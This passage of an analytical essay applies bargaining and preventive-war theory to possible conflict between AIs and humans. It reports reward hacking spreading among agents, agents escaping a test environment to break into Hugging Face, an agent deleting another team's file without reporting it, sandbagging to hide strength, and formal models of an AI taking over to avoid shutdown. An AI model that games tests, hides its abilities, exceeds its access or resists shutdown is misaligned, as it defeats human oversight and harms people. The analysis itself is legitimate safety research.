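AIs that aren't copies of one another face the ordinary problems of bargaining, which Assadi reduces to two. Each may know things that it can't credibly reveal, and none can easily bind itself to keep a promise. Some people expect AIs to solve both by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that neural networks are more like brains than like verifiable software, so reading one doesn't reveal what it will do. Another proposal is the treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. But one party could hide a flaw in the bot that a less capable party might be unable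 to find. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

An AI invited to revolt by an apparent copy of itself would also have to consider whether a developer had sent the invitation as a test. Developers can run tests like this on thousands of copies, and they can learn a good deal about the others from how one copy behaves. This advantage shrinks if the model can tell a test from a real invitation.

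### Copies on opposite sides of a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises provide some evidence of what copies of the same model do when people put them on opposite sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

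The copies showed no sign of solidarity. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options by turn 4, and one had defeated the other by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached them on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2, however, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Across all the games, no player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

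Payne assigned the models to opposing sides, and the game had no option for joining forces against the humans who ran it, so it can't show whether copies would unite if they were free to choose. It does show that these models would take up opposing roles and pursue them aggressively, which fits a future in which AIs fight for rival human states. However, each model played its own copy only once, which is very little evidence about any particular model, and some of the prompts encouraged boldness by telling players that an opportunity might not come again.

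Payne's results also show why a model shouldn't be judged from a single setting. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated much further and won three-quarters.

### How bad behaviour spreads among agents

AIs don't need to agree on a plan to influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how reward hacking spreads among AI agents. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task properly. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked, and about 80 per cent of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

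Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by a set of tests, one of which was wrong and always failed correct code. The instructions forbade cheating to pass that test, but an agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

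Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that a cheat marked as accepted acts as a kind of permission, and that any cheat in the record also shows agents a method that works.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and put one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. The agents were all copies of one model, so copies don't always act alike, and their behaviour depends heavily on what they have just seen.

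Several results suggest that the agents were not joining a movement. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat did not increase cheating, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. The habit also faded easily. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation did cheat more often if they had seen an accepted cheat (70 per cent compared with 32 per cent), but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

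Other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

Some agents have resisted cheating by others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared their results. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked fake proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and boycotted the system, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. Their boycott resembles the joint strike that Goldstein imagines as the first step towards AI government, but these agents were defending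 rules humans had set.

AI agents showed less resistance in a real incident in July 2026. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that bad behaviour seems to have spread through messages between agents, and finds no evidence that any agent tried to report it. The foundation isn't sure how strongly the messages influenced the agents that found them, because those agents had probably already begun looking for ways to cheat.

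### Cheating on a task and turning against humans

The OpenAI agents worked together and caused real harm to outsiders, but they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The commentary *AI: the swarm is here* quotes OpenAI as saying that they stayed narrowly focused on those answers throughout. Harming outsiders to cheat on a test is serious misconduct, but it isn't a rebellion against humans.

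Cheating of this sort is common, but its frequency varies greatly between models. The UK's AI Security Institute found it in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes crossing boundaries that an agent should have respected. For example, one agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

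| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models differ so much, even when they come from the same developer, that it makes little sense to generalise about how "AI" behaves. The best models' low rates of cheating are encouraging, but we can infer little from them about groups. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a team of 20 independent agents would have a 15 per cent chance of including at least one that cheats, and Vaid's experiments show how far one example can spread.

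Scores on this test don't measure hostility to humans, and hostile AIs might score low by behaving well until they were ready to act. Better evidence of a shared aim would be agents from several developers giving up success on their own tasks, across many unrelated situations, to protect other AIs or weaken human control. Neither Vaid's experiments nor Gray Swan's comparison tested for that.

Training could still turn task cheating into something worse. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Every copy of such a model would start with the same fault, without any coordination. That alone wouldn't make the copies act together, because AIs that each deceived their own users to look successful would have nothing to gain from one another. They would have a reason to cooperate if training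 had also left them with a goal they could achieve only as a group, such as preventing humans from shutting them down.

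## Why would a stronger side fight instead of bargain?

Even if many AIs united behind a goal of their own and built enough force to win a war, they would go to war only if they preferred fighting to what they could get by threatening to fight. An armed robber rarely needs to shoot, because most people hand over the wallet.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) wrote in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is that wars keep happening even though they are costly. He treats war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. For example, two countries are dividing $100, and each can spend $20 on a war that gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth an average of $30 to each country ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split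 that gives each of them more than $30. Even a country that is likely to win therefore has no obvious reason to fight, because it could use its strength to demand a larger share.

Goldstein applies a version of this model to AIs and humans, where p is the AI side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resources at stake that a war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left.

1. War is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side, so it should refuse any smaller share.
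2. War is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans, so they should refuse any smaller share too.
3. Humans get whatever the AI side doesn't, so the AI side's share can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's paper misprints this limit as (1 − p)(1 − d).)
4. Both sides prefer peace if the AI side's share lies between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). This is the bargaining range, and its width is always d.

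If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, then p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Both sides are better off with any deal that gives the AI side between 40 and 60 per cent than they would be by fighting. If the AI side instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 5 per cent, it should hold out for at least 94 per cent. Humans should accept anything above about 1 per cent, so a peaceful deal would leave them with between about 1 and 6 per cent.

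Peace can therefore be rational for both sides and still leave humans with very little. An AI side that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would offer humans close to 1 per cent of the total. How bad that would be depends on the size of the total. One per cent of an economy a thousand times as large as today's would be ten times today's economy, but 1 per cent of today's farmland would not feed today's population.

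DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and algorithmic trading. An AI side might get its 94 per cent without formal negotiations, through lawsuits, lobbying and prices, backed by an implicit threat of force.

### When wealth and strength don't match

In this model, a side gains from war only if it can expect to end up with a larger share than it already has, so economic dominance can make an AI attack less likely. An evenly matched AI side that owned nothing would have a strong motive to fight, since war would be worth 40 per cent of the world's resources to it. But if AIs already held 95 per cent and had a 99 per cent chance of winning, they would lose by attacking, because a war that destroyed 5 per cent would be worth only 94 per cent to them.

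Economic dominance by AIs could make an attack by humans more likely. Suppose AIs held 80 per cent of all resources, but humans still controlled most of the weapons and had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. If the war destroyed a fifth of everything and the winner took the rest, humans could expect to gain 56 per cent of the original resources on average, compared with the 20 per cent they held before. In this model, the temptation to attack comes from a mismatch between wealth and military strength, whereas the five-step argument assumes that AIs will attack once they become rich and then strong. Even a large mismatch should lead the two sides to redivide resources rather than fight, unless something prevents them from reaching an agreement.

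Fearon's result holds only if there is some true chance that each side would win, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the stakes can be divided. Land, energy and computing are easy to divide. Fearon thinks that even stakes that are hard to divide can usually be shared through payments, links to other issues or random allocation, and he mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to distribute construction contracts. A right to switch an AI off is harder to split, partly because any deal about it would also change who would win a later war.

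We can be less sure that the condition about gambling holds for AIs than for governments. Fearon says a leader who likes risking defeat is like a compulsive gambler and will eventually lose the state, and he suggests Hitler as a possible rare example. An AI's attitude to risk would come from its training, and an AI that likes gambling could get its first real chance to seize power without ever having lost anything.

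### Disagreement about who would win

If each of Fearon's two countries is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both $80. More generally, in Goldstein's version, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − d).

The less a war would destroy, the smaller the misjudgement of each side's chances that can rule out a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 per cent. Two sides that each put their chance at 60 per cent can still settle on a roughly even split. If war would destroy only 5 per cent, the limit falls to about 105 per cent. In that case, if the AI side correctly puts its chance at 99 per cent, no deal is possible once humans believe theirs is 7 per cent instead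 of 1 per cent.

Goldstein gives several reasons why people would find it hard to judge AIs' strength:

- Tests of AI ability mostly measure the share of questions or tasks a model gets right, and nobody knows how to turn that into a chance of winning a war.
- Humans and AIs have never fought, whereas rival states often have a long record of earlier wars to go by.
- The fighting might be over networks and information instead of territory, at speeds people can't follow.
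- Some weapons would affect only one side. Germs and poison gas kill people but might do nothing to machines.
- Developers can't read off from a neural network how it would approach a problem, and models can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline in Payne's simulated nuclear crises is a small example of the last difficulty.

Goldstein accepts that two sides can be uncertain about who would win a war and still agree on the odds. If both think the chances are even, they can settle easily. He expects their estimates to differ for three further reasons: AIs may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways, people may assume that AIs will always be docile and so put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent, and both sides have a reason to bluff. The first reason seems the weakest for today's models, which learn largely from human writing,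 including the same military history that their opponents have read. Overconfidence is a more serious worry, because people who think AIs could never resist won't see any reason to offer them terms.

Bluffing matters most, because it stops the two sides from correcting their mistakes by talking. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go. A lasting disagreement therefore requires private information and a reason to hide or distort it. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms. An AI under human control would have a reason to hide its strength, because its developers would probably retrain it or switch it off if it showed that it could win a war. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) warns that misaligned AIs would have reason to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tasks where good work would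 reduce their chance of a successful rebellion.

Hidden strength is a kind of private information that makes peace especially difficult. Humans would offer too little because they underrated the AI, and the AI couldn't prove its strength without inviting a shutdown. Humans can hide things too, for instance by staging fake opportunities for AIs to escape. If this makes AIs underrate their own chances of winning a war, it makes peace easier, because a deal fails only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to too much.

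To improve each side's estimates of the other, Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily useful abilities, more research on how models work internally, war games involving AI, and AIs that weigh evidence much as people do. Fighting also corrects these estimates, which is one reason many wars end in a settlement before either side is destroyed, but this would help little if the first attack decided the war.

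### Keeping a war limited

Two sides at war still share an interest in not destroying everything. Goldstein represents their choice as a stag hunt, a game in which a player benefits from cooperating only if the other player cooperates too. In the table, the first number in each cell is the AI side's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
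|---|---|---|
| AIs fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| AIs fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back by limiting their attacks, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If the chance that the other side will hold back is x, holding back is worth 0.4x and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2x. Holding back is better only if x is more than one half, so each side needs some reason to trust the other to do the same.

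The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this trust often comes from focal points, which are obvious places to stop. If people have to choose the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. China and the United States fought each other in the Korean War but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Coastlines, borders, and the line between nuclear and other weapons can also be focal points. These limits are easier to keep when both sides have similar things to lose, because each can then spare the other's cities to protect its own.

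Goldstein thinks most of these focal points would be missing in a war between AIs and humans. AIs may have no civilians, cities or homeland. If any AI can be put to military use, humans have no civilian AIs to spare in return for the safety of human civilians. AIs' data centres may also be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many of their own people.

Some of this seems overstated. Data centres, power stations and chip factories are easy to spot and hard to replace, and a nuclear weapon would destroy them just as it would a city. Humans and AIs can also talk to each other, so neither side would have to guess the other's limits. Goldstein himself borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Humans might announce, for example, that if the AIs attacked a particular city, humans would destroy a particular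 computing cluster. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that any fighting could centre on its borders. Payne's games are less encouraging. In nearly all of them, the models crossed the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, which is one of the clearest focal points humans have.

A lack of limits makes a war worse, but it doesn't necessarily make one more likely. In Goldstein's numbers, a war that both sides limit leaves 80 per cent of the resources and a total war leaves 20 per cent. Two evenly matched sides would each insist on at least 40 per cent if they expected a limited war, but would accept anything above 10 per cent if they expected a total war. The prospect of total war therefore leaves much more room for a deal, which is the idea behind deterrence.

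### What an AI could gain by rebelling

The bargaining model measures everything in shares of resources, but an AI might not value resources in proportion to their amount. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) compares what an AI could expect from cooperating with what it could expect from rebelling, given that rebellion could succeed or fail. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had made an early case for instrumental convergence. Shulman finds that case less alarming for AIs that might defeat humans but can't be confident of doing so, because their lower chance of success also gives them less motive to try.

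Let C be the value of cooperation to the AI, S the value of a successful rebellion and F the value of a failed one. With a chance p of success, rebellion is the better choice if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

which means that p must be greater than (C − F)/(S − F). Suppose failure is worth 0 and success is worth 100. If humans plan to delete the AI soon, so that cooperation is worth only 1, the AI should rebel whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If cooperation is worth 60, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. Humans can change C without making the AI any weaker.

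If nobody can build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggests that developers could give AIs wants that take few resources to satisfy, and that humans could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from a successful rebellion. An AI that only wanted to keep one data centre running could get nearly everything it wanted from a contract, while one that wanted as many theorems proved as possible would always have more to gain from controlling every computer on Earth.

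Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal, that developers satisfy wants they never intended an AI to have when doing so takes few resources. Refusing such a want needlessly turns an AI that might have cooperated into an adversary. The proposal applies only if the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously, and if granting its wish would not make it much less useful or risk making it more ambitious.

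An AI's attitude to risk can matter as much as the size of its wants. Forethought considers a misaligned AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. The price is far lower if developers have trained it to care less about each extra dollar as it gets richer. In Forethought's main example, the AI values w dollars at

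1 − e^(−0.01w)

which never rises above 1, however large w becomes. A 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. It should then cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) is more than 0.5, which takes a payment of about $394. Spread over time, this is a wage of about ten cents a day. Even if the number 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would accept about $3.9 million.

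These low prices depend on the AI thinking it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. If it put the chance of payment at 49 per cent, no sum would be enough, because the offer could never be worth more than 0.49. For the same reason, Forethought does not expect such deals to work with AIs that are almost certain they would win.

Training an AI to be risk-averse is another weak point, because developers can offer it real gambles over small sums but not over the universe. Forethought reports early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over imperfectly to enormous hypothetical ones. But an AI's answer to a question about ruling the universe is limited evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

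### An AI that humans might switch off

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies the motive of self-preservation. In its main example, an AI earns one unit of reward at every step while it keeps running, and it values a reward one step away at 99 per cent of a reward now (a discount factor of 0.99). At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that humans will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead take over immediately, after which it is always safe from shutdown.

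1. If it cooperates, its expected reward is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25.
2. If it takes over, it gives up this step's reward and then earns one unit at every later step, which is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99.
3. Takeover therefore pays if it costs less than 99 − 50.25, or about 49 steps of reward.

This AI would give up almost half the value of its whole future to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown. A less patient AI would give up much less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent shutdown risk, takeover is worthwhile only if the losses from it are worth less than 3.7 steps of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI wouldn't take over even if there were no losses and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent at every step.

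Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability s, and failure is worth nothing, the 99 in step 3 becomes 99 × s.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Highest cost worth paying, in steps of reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48.75 |
| 90% | 38.9 |
| 75% | 24.0 |
| 60% | 9.2 |
| 51% | 0.2 |
| 50% | Not worth trying, even at no cost |

This AI has a reason to fight only if its chance of winning is above 50%. Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AGI will "almost inevitably" have an incentive to get rid of its off switch. His formula supports that conclusion only if the AI is patient and fairly sure of winning with little loss to itself.

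The shutdown risk matters just as much. If humans reduced it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step, cooperation would be worth about 91, and the AI would need a 92 per cent chance of success to justify a takeover, even if the attempt itself did it no harm. If the risk were zero, the AI would never take over, because victory is assumed to bring it only safety. That assumption is unrealistic for an AI that wants more resources. If victory also multiplied its reward by ten, a chance of just over 5 per cent would justify the same harmless attempt at the original shutdown risk. Saklakov's figures describe an AI that mainly wants to survive, and are of little use for predicting what one with unlimited wants would do.

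Saklakov then adds a human player, who can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. He argues that peace can't be stable if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, because humans who understand its incentives will strike first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to hold back. But neither player in this game can make an offer. In Fearon's model, they would look for terms that both prefer to fighting, such as a lower risk of shutdown or a payment for good behaviour. Saklakov's result is a good reason not to leave an AI with nothing to lose, but it doesn't show that war is the only outcome.

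In the game, peace also depends on whether each side can show the other that it has no reason to attack. If humans can't tell that a safe AI is safe, they may shut it down anyway, and an AI that expects this has more reason to resist.

### When fighting costs almost nothing

Goldstein's analysis leaves out AIs so strong that they would lose almost nothing by fighting, but his formula gives some idea of what would happen as AIs approached that strength.

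| AI side's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Humans' share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% to 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

The range never vanishes, but in the last row it is so narrow that negotiating a deal and checking that humans kept it could use more of the AI side's resources than a war would. What happened to people would then depend on things the model leaves out, such as whether AIs cared about them even slightly or needed the places where they lived.

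Fearon's version of the model counts each side's losses from fighting separately. Even if the AI side lost nothing by fighting, humans would expect to lose almost everything, so they would accept nearly any terms that let them live. The AI side could then gain slightly more from their surrender than from defeating them. Fearon also measures the losses from war relative to the value of winning. An AI with modest wants might not think winning was worth even very small losses, whereas one with unlimited wants would have a reason to take the last 0.1 per cent.

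How much bargaining protects humans also depends on how long AIs would stay within the range that Goldstein studies. A machine economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and its military power could grow just as quickly. If humans and AIs agreed to a fair division while they were evenly matched, AIs might no longer honour it once fighting would do them little harm.

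## Does a fast shift in power make war more likely?

Humans and AIs could end up fighting even if both knew exactly how a war would go and both preferred a deal. If humans expected AIs to break a deal made today once the AIs were stronger, humans might choose to fight while they could still win.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. A preventive war is one that a declining side starts before its rival grows stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the Gulf's oil, it could have pushed up the price, whatever Saddam Hussein intended when he took Kuwait. Humans could likewise have a reason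 to fight AIs that would never have attacked them.

### A two-period example

Suppose humans and an AI side share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans would win a war with probability q1 now and q2 later. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest for good.

1. A war now settles both periods, so it is worth 2 × q1 × (1 − d) to humans.
2. If humans wait, the AI side holds all the bargaining power in the second period. It will offer them only what they could then expect from fighting, which is q2 × (1 − d).
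3. To keep the peace now, the AI side can offer at most the whole of the first period's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + q2 × (1 − d) to humans.
4. Humans prefer war now if 2 × q1 × (1 − d) is greater than 1 + q2 × (1 − d), which is the same as (2 × q1 − q2) × (1 − d) > 1.

Suppose d is 0.2 and q1 is 0.8, so that war now is worth 1.28 to humans. They fight if their chance of winning will fall below 0.35. If it will fall to 0.1, for example, peace is worth at most 1.08, whereas if it will fall only to 0.5, peace can be worth as much as 1.40.

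The war is a waste for both sides, and it leaves the AI side with 0.32 on average. To prevent it, the AI side would have to give humans the whole first prize and 0.28 of the second. It would happily agree to this in advance, because it would still keep 0.72. But in the second period humans can get only 0.08 by fighting, so the AI side has no reason to hand over the other 0.20.

The example assumes that humans act as one, that both sides know the odds, that the loser never recovers and that both periods matter equally. It also assumes that a human victory would leave as much to enjoy as an AI victory, which is doubtful because people who destroyed the AIs would lose everything the AIs produced. If a war destroyed 40 per cent of the prize instead of 20, humans wouldn't fight however far their chances were going to fall. Even with d at 0.2, no future decline could make war worthwhile for them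 unless their present chance of winning was above 62.5 per cent.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

The same reasoning works for a longer future. However many periods there are, the best possible peace gives humans the whole prize for one period and then, over the remaining periods, as much as a war started at that point would be worth to them.

| Periods | Humans' chance of winning | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Do humans fight? |
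|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls from 80% to 10% | 1.28 | 1.08 | Yes |
| 2 | Falls from 80% to 50% | 1.28 | 1.40 | No |
| 10 | Falls from 80% to 50% after one period | 6.40 | 4.60 | Yes |
| 10 | Falls from 80% to 50% in nine equal steps | 6.40 | 6.52 | No |
| 10 | Falls from 80% to 10% in nine equal steps | 6.40 | 6.20 | Yes |

A longer future makes humans more willing to fight, because winning now secures more of it. The speed of the decline also matters. With ten periods, a sudden fall to 50 per cent causes war, but a gradual one does not. A large enough decline causes war even when it is gradual, as with the fall to 10 per cent in the last row, where the shortfall is only 0.20. If that fall happened all at once, the shortfall would be 4.68, and the AI side would need to find a way to guarantee humans far more.

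Under the general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In his model of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers and both sides care a great deal about the future. War then follows if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d, where d is the share of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, the fall has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy 5 per cent, a fall of just over 5 points is enough.

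One result seems to show that gradual shifts in power are safe, and people sometimes take comfort from it. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models disputes over sources of strength, such as territory. Powell explains that the two sides never fight in this model as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) gives a formula for how the division of resources changes over time. Suppose one side's chance of winning is 50 per cent plus 0.4 times its share of the resources, it values the next period at 90 per cent of this one, and a war would cost it a tenth of the resources' total value. If it starts with 10 per cent of the resources, its rival avoids war by letting that share rise to 17 per cent, then 24 per cent, and eventually about 67 per cent.

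In that model, power shifts only because one side gives something up. This fits part of the AI case, since humans decide how many chips, factories and weapons to put under AI control. It doesn't fit strength that AIs gain from better algorithms, because that requires no concession. For growth without concessions, Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Smooth AI progress is therefore safer than sudden progress, but it could still lead to war if it goes on long enough.

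Goldstein expects AI progress to be partly smooth and partly sudden. Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly at a certain scale, and AIs that improve AI could speed up progress. He also points out that some concessions can't be made in small steps. If humans granted AIs a limited right to improve themselves, the AIs would gain some power and could use it to demand more.

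Steady growth in AI forces can abruptly change each side's odds of winning a war. Suppose AI forces go from half the size of human forces to twice their size. In Hirshleifer's contest success function, humans' chance of winning falls from 67 to 33 per cent if decisiveness is 1, but from 94 to 6 per cent if decisiveness is 4. In the two-period example, humans would fight if decisiveness is 4 but not if it is 1. It is therefore hard to predict from a smooth trend in AI ability how suddenly the military balance would change.

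### Who would strike first

The declining side has a motive to act early, while the rising side is usually better off waiting. In the two-period example, the AI side gets 0.32 on average from a war now, but 0.92 if it gives up the entire first prize and humans leave it alone. A patient AI that expected to grow stronger would therefore have a reason to cooperate for now.

Fear of a human attack doesn't change this by itself. If the odds are the same whoever starts the war, the AI side loses nothing by letting humans start it. The calculation changes if striking first improves a side's odds. Suppose the AI side would win 40 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but would have no chance if humans first cut the power to its data centres. Attacking now is then worth 0.64, and waiting is worth 0.92 times the chance that humans don't attack. The AI side should strike first if it thinks humans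 are more than 30 per cent likely to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preemptive war, fought to forestall an immediate attack, from preventive war, fought over a long-term shift in power. Fearon compares the preemptive case to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust through repeated dealings, because whoever trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders believed in 1914 that striking first was a huge advantage, but they had believed it for years while living in peace. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle, by shrinking the set of deals that neither side would break.

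The two motives could reinforce each other. If humans planned a preventive shutdown, AIs that would otherwise have waited could launch a preemptive attack.

### What happened when states were overtaken

The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, which made them willing to risk a world war. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint toward Austria-Hungary in the Balkans once it was stronger, nobody would have believed it. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made war more likely in combination with other causes.

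Preventive motives can be hard to see in the historical record. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, a side that wants a preventive war may provoke its rival into starting it, as Germany did by insisting that Russia mobilise first. He adds that a shift in power can trigger war without one side overtaking the other. Statistical tests are also difficult because the theory is about the future that leaders expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that a test needs a measure of those expectations, which figures for the power that states actually had don't provide.

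Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) is the best-known attempt to count the cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. It lists 16 from the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. Allison called this pattern the "Thucydides Trap," after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

Critics dispute how he chose the cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it isn't clear what counts as a case. Britain stood by while Prussia created a powerful German Empire in 1871, then fought that empire in 1914, which could count as a single case that ended in war or as two cases, only the second of which did. The list also includes the Cold War, although the Soviet economy never overtook the American one. It treats the First World War as a clash between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain,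 whereas in Fearon's account Germany took its risks because it was losing ground to Russia. Even if all 16 cases are sound, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that shifts in power had only sometimes led to war, and that authoritarian leaders had started preventive wars but no democracy had. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a later counterexample, since its supporters justified it largely by the weapons Iraq might acquire. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts the fast growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never treated as a military threat, with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear weapon. Japan and West Germany grew richer but chose not to build powerful armed forces, while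 a nuclear weapon would change Iran's position almost overnight.

These cases suggest that sudden military gains are more dangerous than economic growth, which is somewhat reassuring about AIs that get rich without controlling weapons. But the same AI model can run a company or plan an attack, and a rival can't easily tell which use its owners intend.

Better information about a rival doesn't always make war less likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 partly because it had become surer of what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to grant it. Research that revealed an AI's goals could also make war more likely if those goals were bad enough.

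### Halting AI progress, and hiding it

Declining states have usually had to attack a rival to stop it from growing. Humans can limit AI's growth without attacking it, at least for now, because people still build the data centres and decide which models to train.

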